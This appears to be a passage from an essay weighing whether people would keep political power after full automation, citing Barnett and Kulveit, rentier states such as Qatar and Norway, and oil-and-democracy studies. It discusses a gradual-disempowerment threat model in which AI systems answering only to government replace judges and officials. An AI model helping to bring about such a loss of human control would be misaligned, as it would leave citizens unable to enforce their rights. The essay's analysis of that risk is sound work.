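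Barnett and colleagues argue that rich people have less political power than is commonly believed. If the rich could coordinate to stop redistribution, they argue, progressive income taxes would already be gone and spending on the poor would have been cut. The American elections of 2026 offer some support for this view. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and other supporters of data centres gave money to leading Republican campaign groups, according to American Journal News, and Republicans lost both houses after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. But voters had many other reasons for their choice. Most of them also still have jobs that the economy needs, so neither the election nor the history of the welfare state shows what would happen after full automation.

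Pensioners are a better test, because governments already spend heavily on people who have stopped working. But pensioners have paid taxes for decades, vote in large numbers and have children who work. People whose labour had never been needed would have only their votes and whatever sympathy others felt for them.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The evidence from these countries is mixed. Qatar pays its citizens generously but gives them little say in government. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became very rich from oil while most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one while saving much of the money in a public fund. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and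 Victor Menaldo found no such effect in a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, while Michael Ross found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980.

Norway's example suggests setting up public ownership and legal rights while governments still need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track AI's share of GDP and how many major business decisions AI systems make, so that people notice a loss of influence early. But a constitutional right to energy would need judges to uphold it and officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems that answered only to the government had replaced those judges and officials, people would have no obvious way to enforce the right.
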